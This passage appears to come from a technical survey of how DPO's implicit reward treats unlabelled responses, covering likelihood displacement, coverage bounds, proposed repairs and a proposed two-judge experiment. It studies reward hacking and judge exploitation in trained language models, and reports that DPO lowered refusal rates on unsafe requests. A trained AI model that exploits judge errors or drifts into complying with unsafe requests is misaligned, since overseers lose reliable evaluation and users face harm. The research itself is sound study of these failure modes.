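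The pairs also affected policies in which the keyword was not linked to quality. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs and used them to train two such policies with PPO. The keyword's rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, much less than in the policy that had written the pairs. All these results depend on a link between keyword and quality that the experimenters deliberately trained into a model, so they do not show how often such links arise in ordinary training.

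PPO and DPO had the same outcome here, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the online methods produced far more bold text than offline DPO. The studies may have differed because of how often the feature appeared in the original pairs. The keyword distinguished the two responses in 41% of pairs, so the fixed labels already contained about as much evidence for it as training could use. The reward model preferred the keyword in 76.9% of pairs with similar content, and DPO's implicit reward did so in 74.4%. Bold text was so rare in the starting policy that few of the original pairs can have contained it, and online training could produce more. But the two studies also differed in learning rate and penalty, and neither varied only how often the feature appeared.

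## How DPO's implicit reward scores responses no one labelled

Most of the responses a policy could write appear in no labelled pair, but DPO changes their probabilities too, so their implicit rewards must come from something other than their own labels.

### What one label leaves open

Take a prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A single label prefers a to b. Since the reference model finds a and b equally probable, the DPO loss reduces to

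$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Response c does not appear in it. With β = 0.1, we can compare two policies, each named after the share of its output that is c.

| | Probabilities of a, b, c | Implicit rewards of a, b, c | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% policy | 0.79, 0.01, 0.20 | +0.07, −0.37, 0.00 | 0.498 |
| 92% policy | 0.079, 0.001, 0.92 | −0.16, −0.60, +0.15 | 0.498 |

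Both policies make a 79 times as probable as b, so their losses are equal. Yet the 92% policy produces the preferred response only a fifth as often as the reference model does, and the response no one labelled has its highest implicit reward. The label constrains only the difference between the rewards of a and b, which is 0.44 in both rows.

A second label comparing a with c would separate the two policies. Real datasets seldom provide it, because they usually have one pair per prompt and the number of possible responses is enormous. The only general upper limit on a response's implicit reward is $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because no probability can exceed one. For c the limit is 0.16, which the 92% policy has almost reached. The limit is higher for responses that are rarer under the reference model, and is 1.38 for a response that the model writes once in a million times.

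Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, describe how bad the permitted policies can be. They assume that each response occurs in only one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses approach zero probability and the preferred ones keep some, however little, so nearly everything the policy writes may lie outside the dataset. The constant β affects how fast the policy gets there but, in their words, "cannot alter the final destination". The best reward difference for a pair is finite only if labellers disagree about that pair, as in the formatting example, and most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair.

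### What training does with the freedom

Although the loss permits the 92% policy, training may not produce it. Training starts at the reference model and follows the gradient for a limited time, so the result depends on the reference model, which parameters the responses share, and when training stops.

Suppose first that each response has its own adjustable number, its logit, and that probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The gradient then raises a's logit, lowers b's by the same amount and leaves c's unchanged. By the time a is 79 times as probable as b, c's probability has fallen from 20% to 5%, because a's has risen by more than b's has fallen. This run produces neither policy in the table.

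Now suppose the reference model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20, as it might if another model wrote the preferred response. The same changes to the logits give the same loss, but c rises to 53%, because b held most of the probability and a started too low to take up much of what b lost. If training moved the logits twice as far, a would take up that probability and c would return to 20%, so stopping early is not always the cautious choice.

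Parameters that responses share can have a much stronger effect. Suppose that a network places the answers "No", "Never" and "Yes" on a scale of agreement at −1, −2 and +2, and multiplies these positions by a single number to get its logits. If training can change only that number, it has to raise it to favour "No" over "Never". Each unit of increase lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 2.

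| What training can change | Starting probabilities of a, b, c | Probabilities when the DPO loss reaches 0.498 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate logit for each response | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.936, 0.012, 0.053 |
| A separate logit for each response | 0.01, 0.79, 0.20 | 0.235, 0.235, 0.529 |
| One shared number | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | "Yes" above 0.999 |

In the last row, a one-unit increase brings "Yes" to 88% and "No" down to 9%, while the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.644.

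Words shared between responses can also raise the probability of responses no one labelled. Fisch and colleagues analyse a policy that draws each word independently, so a response's probability depends only on which words it contains. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, all equally likely at first, and a label prefers "good clear answer" to "bad clear answer". Training raises the logit of "good", lowers that of "bad" and leaves the other two unchanged. Once "good" has risen by 2 and "bad" has fallen by 2, the probability of the preferred sentence has dropped from 1.6% to 0.9%, and that of "good good good" has reached 47%. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in this model, probability moves towards strings that repeat whichever word best distinguishes the winner from the loser.

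The same mechanism can also be useful. If the scale in the three-answer example measured quality instead of agreement, c would be the best response, and training would have found it without a label. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this can happen when the true score and the policy's logits are both linear functions of known features, and the labelled responses vary enough in those features. DPO can then raise the probability of the best response, even though no pair contains it, while the probability of every response in the data falls or stays the same. So whether a fall in the preferred response's probability is a problem depends on whether the difference between the two labelled responses still corresponds to quality further along the scale.

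### When the preferred response loses probability

Several groups noticed that DPO often makes both responses in a pair less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call the displacement catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses and benign if it moves to equally good ones.

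Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, and the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. To rule out most of these, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. The figures below are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

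| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |

The last case shows the largest fall in probability, but it is harmless because the model still agrees, just with different capitalization or an extra space. In the first three cases, where the two labelled answers meant nearly the same thing, probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. Models without the preliminary fine-tuning behaved similarly.

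A language model computes a hidden vector from the text so far and scores each possible next token $z$ by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector, $W_z$. When DPO trains on a single pair of one-token answers, with $y_w$ preferred and $y_l$ rejected, the log-probability of any other token $z$ grows in proportion to $\langle W_z,\, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$, apart from a term that is the same for all such tokens. If the two labelled answers have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

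For longer responses the hidden vectors matter too. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES, short for centred hidden embedding similarity:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The derivation treats hidden vectors as free parameters, assumes very small training steps and sets certain coefficients, which were found to be mostly positive, to one. Despite these simplifications, it predicted real runs well. The test used groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score, with separate training on each group. The preferred responses lost more probability the higher the score was, without exception, and gained probability when the score was low. Ranking the pairs by how many edits turn one response into the other did not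 predict these changes.

The practical danger appeared in an experiment that used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model classified each as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. But the models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

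No label had favoured compliance over refusal. The reward model's ranking of refusals did not explain the result either, since breaking those ties at random led to similar drops. The policies moved towards compliant answers because two refusals differ from each other in ways that have little to do with refusing. Razin and colleagues expect displacement to often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record, and say it is hard to predict which long responses will gain probability.

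### A reward model fitted to the same pairs

The labels leave the same gap for a reward model. Fitting it to the single preference for a over b teaches it to score a higher, but its score for c depends on how its parameters generalise. The label equally supports two reward models that both put a 0.44 above b but score c differently. If the reward model puts c 0.07 below a, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 produces the 20% policy, and if it puts c 0.31 above a, the same procedure produces the 92% policy.

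Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use this correspondence to prove that if a reward model fits the labels as well as possible, any policy that is optimal for it under the KL penalty also minimises the DPO loss. The policy's implicit reward equals the reward model's score up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO can also learn to favour any overrated response that PPO could exploit in such a reward model.

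They add that DPO has further solutions that PPO cannot reach. Their example again has three responses, but the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. DPO's loss allows a policy that writes the third response 90% of the time, whereas the penalised objective rules that policy out. The example depends on the probability being exactly zero. If it were 0.2, or even one in a billion, every policy that gives each response some probability would be optimal for some reward function, namely its own implicit reward. Language models never assign exactly zero, so the strict part of the theorem does not by itself separate the two methods. Any separation has to come from which reward functions the reward model can learn, and from what happens during training.

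In PPO, the policy generates c in about a fifth of its first responses, and the reward model scores each one. If the score is too high, the search described earlier can begin. DPO doesn't sample or score new responses during training. A response's implicit reward measures how far its probability has moved from the reference model's, so every policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, and searching against that reward would not improve it. An unlabelled response can still gain a great deal of probability, but not because it was sampled and scored well.

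The explicit score also has an advantage, because a developer can cap it, average it over several reward models or test it before any policy trains against it. The KL penalty acts on the responses that the policy actually writes. Xu and colleagues illustrate the penalty's effect with eight prompts, eight possible responses and labels for only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated unlabelled responses, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low. But as the optimum formula shows, an error several times larger than β would overcome the penalty.

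They also report a case with almost no judge error. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect competitive programming solutions from an existing dataset. The original model solved 15.2% of the test problems with 1,000 attempts and ten submissions per problem. After one epoch of DPO it solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments of code, so accurate labels did not stop DPO from moving the model towards code that fails the tests. PPO, which ran the tests on new programs during training, reached 22.4%.

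### How much the labelled responses must cover

Song and colleagues ask what it takes to guarantee a good policy, and their answer depends on *coverage*. They assume that the labelled responses come from the reference model. *Global coverage* then means that some constant $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy. Since a policy could put all its probability on the rarest response, $C$ must be at least one divided by the smallest reference probability. That is 5 in the three-response example. With a response at $10^{-12}$ it is a trillion.

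If the implicit reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's own responses, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If global coverage fails, no guarantee is possible. In one counterexample, the reference model never generates a particular response, and the implicit reward is slightly too low on every response it does generate. The policy then gives those responses slightly too little probability, and the rest goes to the response the reference model never generates. With β = 0.1, an error of only 0.01 gives that response about 9.5% of the policy's probability, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

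For online training, *local coverage* is enough, meaning that the ratio must be bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is because a reward model with scores between $-R$ and $R$ keeps the optimal policy within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference model. DPO has no matching limit, since nothing bounds the implicit reward of a response that does not appear in the loss.

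The contrast is real but weaker than it may sound. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20, and a policy within that limit can still make a response about 485 million times as probable as it was. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be very large and do not claim that local coverage is necessary. The result also assumes an exact optimum under a KL penalty, so it does not apply to the many recipes for mathematical reasoning that omit the penalty. The "true" score in the theorem is the one behind the labels. If a fallible judge supplied the labels, then even when the guarantee holds perfectly, the policy is near the best only by that judge's standard, errors included.

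An experiment by Xu and colleagues is broadly consistent with this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs from a safety dataset whose responses were unlike the model's own. DPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6% to 55.4%. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the same dataset, which brought the labelled responses closer to its own, DPO reached 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without that step. The fine-tuning also taught the model directly to give safe answers, so the closer match may explain only part of the gain.

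### Responses with a single label

A response that appears in only one pair is hardly better covered than one that appears in none, because a single label can easily be wrong by chance. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm that this causes.

Type I reward hacking occurs when a poor response wins its only comparison by luck and training makes it common. A proof that this can happen with DPO uses three responses with true scores between 0 and 1. More than half of the labelled data involve the best response, and the reference model is not far from the best available policy. DPO still has at least about a 10% chance of ending more than 0.15 below that policy, for any dataset size and any β. The loss widens the gap between the lucky response and its rival as far as it can, however few labels favour the lucky one.

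Type II reward hacking is the reverse. The starting policy already favours a good response, but training removes it because it happens to lose its only comparison. Here, with the same minimum probability, DPO ends more than 0.1 below the starting policy.

Rashidinejad and Tian criticise earlier proofs that DPO fails for relying on unbounded scores, on parameters that change even though no sample affects them, or, in the case of Song and colleagues, on events whose probability approaches zero. Their own examples avoid all three by using barely labelled responses instead of unlabelled ones. In these examples, the harm starts with a label that disagrees with the true score, so their result is more about noise in the labels than about extrapolation beyond them.

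### Repairs and what each one fixes

Most of the proposed repairs add a term to the DPO loss that differs between the 20% policy and the 92% policy. The table gives the value of each added term, or of the changed loss, for both policies. Lower is better throughout.

| Quantity that training makes small | 20% policy | 92% policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| χPO loss, β = 0.1, without clipping | 0.426 | 0.491 |
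| KL divergence averaged over the policy's own responses | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| KL divergence averaged over the reference model's responses | 1.20 | 2.74 |
| Negative log-probability of the preferred response | 0.24 | 2.54 |

χPO, or chi-squared preference optimisation, comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. If $z$ is the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for a response, DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$ and χPO's is $\beta(z + \log z)$. The extra term means that a policy can no longer lower the probabilities of a and b by the same factor at no cost. It also corresponds to a much stiffer penalty on leaving the reference model. Making a response 1,000 times as probable adds 6.9 to the logarithm but 1,000 to $z$. For χPO, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed depends on how well the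 data cover the policy one hopes to match, and no longer on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

The guarantee requires pairs sampled from the reference model. When Rashidinejad and Tian tested χPO on pairs that met this condition, its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were about the same as DPO's or slightly higher, at 42.1% against 40.9% and 44.3% against 44.2%. On existing datasets of other models' responses, it did much worse than DPO, at 11.1% against 18.5% and 13.2% against 22.5%. The sampling condition may explain the difference, but the two settings also used different starting models. They also show theoretically that, at small β, χPO remains vulnerable to both kinds of reward hacking from sparse labels if the pairs aren't sampled from the reference model.

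The third row of the table is the penalty used in ordinary online training. Song and colleagues add it to DPO in a method called HyPO, in which the policy samples new responses but no judge scores them. HyPO therefore restrains unlabelled responses as PPO does, but doesn't search for high scores. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. It still fell short of PPO, so the missing penalty probably doesn't explain the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

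Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model but keep training offline. The reward model scores both responses in each pair in advance, and the policy is trained until its implicit rewards for them differ by the same amount as those scores. Because this target is finite, training no longer drives the probability of rejected responses towards zero. It still doesn't determine the implicit reward of c, which is in no pair. Their proof that the method finds the right policy assumes that the pairs include every possible response. A developer can get closer to this by adding unlabelled responses, but the reward model has to score them, and the policy learns any errors in those scores.

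They also add the penalty in the fourth row for further protection, which needs only samples from the reference model. They tested these methods on summarization data in which the longer response won between 20% and 80% of comparisons. The new methods did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and better on biased data.

The simplest repair, in the last row, adds a term that rewards the policy for writing the preferred responses. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, this term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. That filter removes the pairs that cause the drop, those whose two responses the model represents too similarly, but it also discards most of the data. Huang and colleagues show that the extra term does not give a guarantee like χPO's for general language models, because existing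 proofs require a set of policies that contains every mixture of any two of its members.

Rashidinejad and Tian also use such a term, in a method that divides log-probabilities by response length. This method solves their example of a lucky poor response but not that of an unlucky good one. To handle the unlucky good response, they let the labels change during training. Each label drifts towards the value at which its pair would stop affecting the policy. Frequent pairs change the policy substantially before their labels reach that value, but rarely seen pairs do not. The combined method scored 31.5% and 27.0% on the two existing datasets where DPO scored 18.5% and 22.5%. These are general quality scores, so they do not show how much of the gain came from better treatment of rare responses.

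*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses of the DPO family have a different defect. If such a loss improves a policy on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model's probabilities already matched people's preferences. For example, if people prefer one of two answers 60% of the time and the reference model writes it 60% of the time, DPO with β = 0.1 pushes the policy toward writing it about 99% of the time. The paper proposes losses with a separate, explicit penalty that can preserve the reference model's probabilities on such prompts.

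Penalties that keep the policy near the reference model or the labelled responses restrain good extrapolation as well as bad. Even if c were the best response, the table's last four rows would still favour the policy that writes it less. The single label contains no information about whether c is good or bad, so a developer who wants to know needs someone or something to judge c.

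## Whether this extrapolation is a separate way of exploiting a judge

Preference labels leave so much of a policy's behaviour open that one has to examine trained policies to learn where DPO takes them.

### Outputs outside the range of the pairs

In the clearest case, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses they had prepared with known numbers of bold section headings. They then counted the headings in the model's answers to new prompts.

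| Training | Headings in preferred response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| Imitation of the preferred response | 3 | | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

After training on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, the policy turned nearly every word into a heading. It used far more headings than either response in its training pairs, and far more than it had used before. Reversing the labels reversed the change, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the labels determined whether the policy used more or fewer headings. But they cannot have determined how large the increase was, because no response in those pairs had more than three headings.

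The same tendency can improve a model. Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs in which weaker models had written both responses. Imitating the preferred responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. With DPO, the model apparently learned something about what separates a better answer from a worse one and applied it to its own, stronger answers.

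Length behaves somewhat like the headings. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences about dialogue and summaries. The preferred responses were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogues (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and 8% longer in the summaries (37.9 against 35.2). After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. On dialogue, most of that growth came within the first tenth of one pass through the data.

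Park and colleagues did not run the reversed and equal pairs used in the heading experiment, so their result alone does not prove that the small difference in the labels caused the doubling. It is a plausible cause, though, because in the experiments of Shinoda and colleagues, penalising length in the judge's scores was enough to make DPO shorten answers instead of lengthening them.

### Quality that rises and then falls

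A policy can produce responses outside the range of its training pairs without getting worse. In their work on overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues examined when quality suffers by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

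As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak penalty peaked within the first quarter of the data, then declined while their KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO, $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also fits these win rates well. This is weak evidence of a shared cause, since a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well and many processes could produce a rise followed by a fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the judge's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which identifies a judge error. In the summarisation experiments, people labelled the pairs, but nobody asked them to rate the final summaries. The declining win rates therefore don't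 show whether those people would have overrated the summaries or immediately rejected them.

Rafailov and colleagues write that the underlying causes in DPO and in RLHF "may be distinct", and for DPO they point to how much freedom the loss leaves the policy. They illustrate this with a small tree in which a policy chooses one of three actions at each step. They first trained the policy to imitate one path, then gave it a single preference between two paths. With all three loss functions, paths outside that pair gained substantial probability and both paths in it lost probability. The experiment contained no mistaken label, so a judge's error cannot have caused the shift to those other paths.

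Length does not fully explain the decline either. Park and colleagues proposed a version of DPO with a length penalty, which helped a good deal in one of their dialogue runs. The run without the penalty reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, while the penalised run improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate. But when Rafailov and colleagues added the penalty to their summarisation runs, win rates still rose and then fell, perhaps even more sharply than without it.

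### How well the implicit reward ranks new responses

Another approach is to test a trained policy's implicit reward as if it were a reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared it with explicit reward models fitted to the same preferences by measuring how often each ranked the preferred response above the rejected one.

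On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. Across five kinds of change in the data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. One of these tests kept the prompts and replaced only the responses with new ones from two versions of Llama-3-8B, and the implicit reward did worse there too.

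In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) made a more controlled comparison. A gold reward model supplied the labels, and both kinds of model started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, optimiser and learning rate. Each then picked the best and worst of 2 to 16 newly generated responses. The explicit model agreed with the gold model more often for every number of responses.

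They suggest that the implicit reward is simply more flexible. An explicit model scores a response with a single vector in its final layer, whereas the implicit reward uses a vector for every token in the vocabulary and adds up a contribution from each position. In a test with randomly flipped labels, DPO could memorise the labels completely, while the explicit model stayed at chance. A method that can fit arbitrary labels has less need to learn a rule that carries over to new responses.

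These differences are moderate, and they do not make explicit reward models reliable on unfamiliar text. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a small reward model agreed with a larger gold model on responses that a policy wrote during PPO. They agreed 75.9% of the time when every token was plausible given the reward model's training data, and 58.1% of the time, not far above chance, when at least one token was not.

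### What the correlation with length shows

The measurement most often cited as evidence of exploitation in DPO compares the implicit reward with response length. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between the two on the labelled responses, but on the policy's own outputs, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. They concluded that out-of-distribution exploitation drives the growth in length, much as in RLHF.

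Part of that correlation would appear even if the policy had no preference for length. This follows from the definition of the implicit reward and is not a point that Park and colleagues make. For one prompt, take all the policy's outputs that are $n$ tokens long. Their average log-ratio is exactly

$$\log\frac{P_\theta(n)}{P_{\text{ref}}(n)} \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid n)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid n)\big),$$

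where $P_\theta(n)$ and $P_{\text{ref}}(n)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model write a response of that length. The logarithm on the left is positive for lengths that training has made more common, so it does measure a preference for length. The divergence on the right compares the wording of responses of equal length. It is never negative, and because it accumulates token by token it is usually larger for longer responses.

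Now imagine a policy that writes responses of the same lengths as the reference model and differs only in wording, by an average divergence of $k$ per token. The left-hand term is zero, and the average log-ratio of an $n$-token response is $kn$. When the changes are small, the variance of the log-ratio is about $2k$ per token. If lengths have mean $\mu$ and variance $V$, length then explains a share

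$$R^2 = \frac{kV}{kV + 2\mu}$$

of the variance in the implicit reward. The constant β cancels. With an average length of 150 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the result is as follows.

| Divergence per token | Total divergence | Variance explained by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 3.0 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 63% |

So a modest change of wording can produce a correlation as strong as the reported one without making any answer longer. In a real policy, the amount of rewording also varies between prompts, which would lower these percentages. They therefore show only that the effect is large enough to matter.

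If a response comes from the reference model instead of the policy, its expected log-ratio is negative at every token, so longer responses should tend to have lower implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues similarly note that when the reference model has been fine-tuned on the preferred responses, the average implicit reward of those responses is roughly a negative KL divergence. A near-zero correlation between length and implicit reward on labelled data might therefore hide a learned preference for length that offsets this downward trend.

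Park and colleagues also tested models trained with the length penalty, whose answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's. The implicit reward still correlated clearly with length on those models' own outputs, which fits the mechanical explanation quite well.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression and found the strongest correlations in the smallest models and in policies that had moved least from the reference model. This does not fit the formula above, by which less movement should mean a weaker correlation. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies more on simple features such as length. If so, the change in length, the left-hand term, would account for much of the correlation in those policies.

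Anyone with samples from both models could separate the two terms by counting how often each model writes answers of a given length. The doubling in answer length is better evidence than the correlation because it shows directly that the length of the policy's answers changed. It does not show whether the labellers would have overrated the longer answers.

### Which judge a DPO policy could exploit

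To support their conclusion, Park and colleagues also argue that the DPO policy is the best possible policy for its own implicit reward, so that reward must be responsible if the policy behaves exploitatively. The premise is correct, but it is true of every policy, including an excellent one and one with random parameters. The average implicit reward of a policy's own outputs is β times its KL divergence from the reference model, so it is positive for any policy that differs from the reference. Neither fact is evidence that a policy has exploited something.

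In RLHF, the corresponding claim is meaningful because the reward model's score for an odd response is already fixed when the policy first writes it, whereas DPO has no earlier score to exploit. Dai and colleagues' experiments with PPO show how a policy can exploit the reward model's scores. As training went on, responses with implausible tokens became more common and the gold score fell. When they penalised such tokens in the estimates of future reward that PPO learns from, both the reward model's score and the gold score kept rising.

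*Reward Bias Substitution* treats both the implicit reward and explicit reward models as proxies for true quality. This is a useful way to classify results. The paper defines its outcomes by what the optimised policy writes and how good that writing is, which can be measured for both DPO and PPO. Calling the implicit reward a proxy in this sense does not imply that the policy searched it for errors.

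The implicit reward does become a judge if someone uses it to label new responses. Lin and colleagues did this with Gemma-2B. Ordinary DPO had brought the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval to 10.1%. Two more rounds of DPO on new responses brought it to 11.1% when the implicit reward chose the pairs and to 13.9% when an explicit reward model did. In those later rounds, a policy could exploit errors in the frozen implicit reward, as it could with any other judge.

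In ordinary offline DPO, the only judge is whoever or whatever labelled the pairs, so the claim that DPO's extrapolation exploits a judge must be about that labeller.

### Copied bias, extended bias and drift

A DPO policy can produce worse responses than its labels would suggest in three ways, each of which relates differently to the labelling judge.

A policy may *copy a bias* from the labels, as it did with the favoured names in Ferrara and colleagues' experiment. The judge overrated responses that fit the bias when it labelled them, and it would overrate the policy's new responses for the same reason.

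Extrapolation may also *extend a bias* beyond the range the labels covered. The 81 headings are an example, and the doubled answers probably are too. The labels favoured the feature, but the judge never assessed responses with so much of it.

Finally, the policy may drift towards responses that the judge would mark down, such as the compliant answers in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment or the meaningless code in Xu and colleagues' programming experiment.

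| | Did the labels favour it? | Would the labelling judge overrate the new outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied bias | Yes, in about the form that the policy produces | Yes |
| Extended bias | Yes, but in a smaller amount | Depends on the judge |
| Drift | No | No |

Copying a judge's bias fully counts as exploiting the judge, but drift does not, however bad the result. The harm from drift comes from how training generalises from the labels, which may all be correct.

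The heading experiment shows why an extended bias is harder to classify. Suppose one judge gives a point for every heading, and another subtracts a point for each heading above or below three. Both score three headings above two, so they label every pair the same way and DPO trains the same policy for both. A response with 81 headings gets 81 points from the first judge, compared with about 6 for a typical response before training. The second judge gives it −78, compared with −3 before. One would say that the policy had found the first judge's weakness and had done terribly by the second judge's standard, although the training was identical.

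The preference for three headings over two affected training, and if more headings do not make a response better, that preference is an error that the policy exploited. The scores the judge would have given to 81 headings had no effect, because nobody collected them. DPO's extrapolation is therefore a separate way for training to go wrong, but it does not search for the judge's errors. It may still lead the policy, by chance, to responses that the judge overrates.

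If the policy extrapolates toward the judge's errors, that need not be pure coincidence. A judge is often a language model trained on much the same text as the policy, so the two may extrapolate alike. If both have come to associate headings with careful answers, the policy will add more headings than the labeled answers contained, and an evaluation by the same judge will rate the results very highly. Because the labels are fixed, judgments the judge never gave can't have caused the policy's changes, but those changes can still correlate strongly with the judge's errors.

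### An experiment to tell them apart

Two judges that agree on every labelled pair but disagree elsewhere would make it possible to measure this directly. Let judge A be an existing reward model, and choose a feature such as the number of headings or tokens. Let $f(y)$ be the amount of the feature in a response and $f_{\max}$ the largest amount in any labelled response. Define judge B by

$$r_B(x,y) = r_A(x,y) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; f(y) - f_{\max}\big).$$

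The penalty is zero on every labelled response, so the two judges give identical scores and labels, and a single DPO run serves for both. The experimenter then samples outputs from the policy before training and at several points during it, and scores each output with A, B and a gold evaluator that was not used for labelling.

| If DPO mainly produces | Judge A's average | Judge B's average | Gold evaluator's average |
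|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | rises | rises equally | rises |
| A copied bias | rises | rises equally | lags behind or falls |
| An extended bias that A overrates | rises | lags behind A or falls | lags behind or falls |
| Drift | falls | falls | falls |

The table can't distinguish an extended bias from drift if judge A also penalizes large amounts of the feature, because both would then lower all three averages. Training on reversed labels can settle that case, as it did for the headings. If the labels drive the change, reversing them should reverse it, whereas drift unrelated to the feature may well go the same way in both runs.

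Training two more policies online from the same model, one against A and one against B, would show how much the judge's scores on new responses add. The policy trained against B should stop near $f_{\max}$ if $\lambda$ is large, because B's scores fall beyond that point. A's scores have no such drop to stop the other policy. If offline DPO overshoots as far as online training against A, extrapolation is as dangerous for this feature as online search. If it overshoots much less, the judge's scores on new responses account for most of the difference.

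Tracking a single feature is not enough to tell whether a correction worked. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a GRPO experiment in which a length penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Anyone tracking only length would have judged the penalty a success. The paper also proves that, in general, no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every test response is known, because the outcome depends on which responses the optimised policy writes. The outputs scored in the two-judge experiment must therefore come from the trained policy, and preferably from policies trained from at least two starting models.

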